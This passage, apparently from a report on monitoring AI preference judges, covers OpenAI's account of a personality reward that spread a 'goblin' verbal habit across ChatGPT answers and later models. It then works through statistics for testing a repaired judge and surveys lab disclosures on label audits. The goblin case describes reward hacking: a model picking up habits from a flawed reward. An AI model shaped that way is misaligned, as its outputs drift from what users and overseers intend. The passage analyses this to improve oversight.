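A later OpenAI case shows how a fault can persist after its source is gone. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins. A reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT gave higher scores to answers with such words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins.

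OpenAI applied the reward only when training that personality, but the habit spread to answers given without the personality. Some of the model's answers also went into the fine-tuning data for later models. OpenAI noticed the pattern in November 2025, when the use of "goblin" had risen by 175%, but did not find the cause until after it released GPT-5.4. It then removed the reward and filtered the training data. By then GPT-5.5 had started training and had the same habit, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the habit.

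A preference pipeline can spread a fault in the same way, although OpenAI does not describe this reward as a judge of preference pairs, and mentions of goblins are mostly harmless. Holding back one stratum doesn't confine the damage to that stratum, so the company running the pipeline has to trace the policy's responses as well as the judge's labels. If engineers have reused those responses to train another model, they need to check that model too.

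### Testing the repaired judge

The company tests the repaired judge on the next week's audit sample, which played no part in finding or fixing the fault. It runs this test even if the repair only restores an earlier version, because the traffic may have changed since that version last ran.

Both the faulty and the repaired judge label the 360 new chat pairs. Suppose they differ on 14% of them and the repaired judge's agreement is 10 points higher. The standard error of that difference is about 1.9 points, so one week of audits is enough to show that the repair improved agreement, but not that agreement is back above 0.78. If true agreement is 0.80, the company would need about 2,600 chat audits, or seven weeks' worth at the normal rate, to have an 80% chance of showing that it is above 0.78.

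Waiting that long would be expensive. A sensible compromise is to let new chat labels back into training after the first week if the repaired judge has clearly improved, its measured agreement is close to the launch baseline, and its anchor results are normal in every stratum. Relabelled pairs from the suspect period can return at the same time. The company can then double its chat audits for the next month.

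Someone who didn't write the repair should approve it, and the company should keep the previous judge available. It is still unclear how soon a team should recalibrate a judge. *PromptOps* found that the best timing depended heavily on the model behind the judge and on cost, so a team can't simply adopt another team's rule.

### What AI laboratories disclose

AI laboratories have published much less about ongoing checks of preference labels than Netflix and Meta have about their product judges. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 says that crowd workers help improve the company's models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing, but it doesn't say how many comparisons they make or whether they also check an AI judge. Anthropic also reports that it automatically screened 15% of the model's reinforcement-learning transcripts and that experts read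 hundreds of transcripts from various sources. These reviews were part of an assessment of the model's behaviour and didn't measure how often preference labels match human choices.

Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), a form for the European market, confirms that the training data included preference data. It does not state whether people or AI models labelled that data, or how anyone checked the labels. The form has no question about this, and Anthropic entered "Not applicable" in the optional field for other information about data processing.

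OpenAI has been more open about particular failures. Its account of the GPT-4o rollback describes how it combines reward signals and how experts test each new model before release. It has since promised to block a release over behavioural problems even when user data looks good. Its account of the goblin investigation reports new tools for auditing model behaviour. Neither account says how often a reward signal matches human judgments, or gives a schedule for measuring this.

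Papers on training with AI feedback sometimes include human checks, but often only one. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) had three experts assess each of 100 samples. The best judge, GPT-5-Thinking, matched their majority preference 75.3% of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a preference pipeline with two stages. In the first, people verify labels and guide the AI models that produce more of them. Pairs of the kinds on which the reward model does badly go back for new labels. In the second, larger stage, two reward models select the data without further human supervision, so a fault shared by both could go unnoticed.

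Meta's monthly comparison of its chat characters' reward model with human annotators is the closest thing to a published record of continuing checks. That model was trained on preference labels, so the comparison doesn't test an AI judge that produces them.

Laboratories may well audit their preference labels without publishing the results, but outsiders can't tell from OpenAI's two accounts or Anthropic's training summary whether such audits take place, how large they are or what they have found. Stanford's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that AI companies in general leave large gaps in what they disclose about training data. Their average score on that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index was 40 out of 100, down from the year before.
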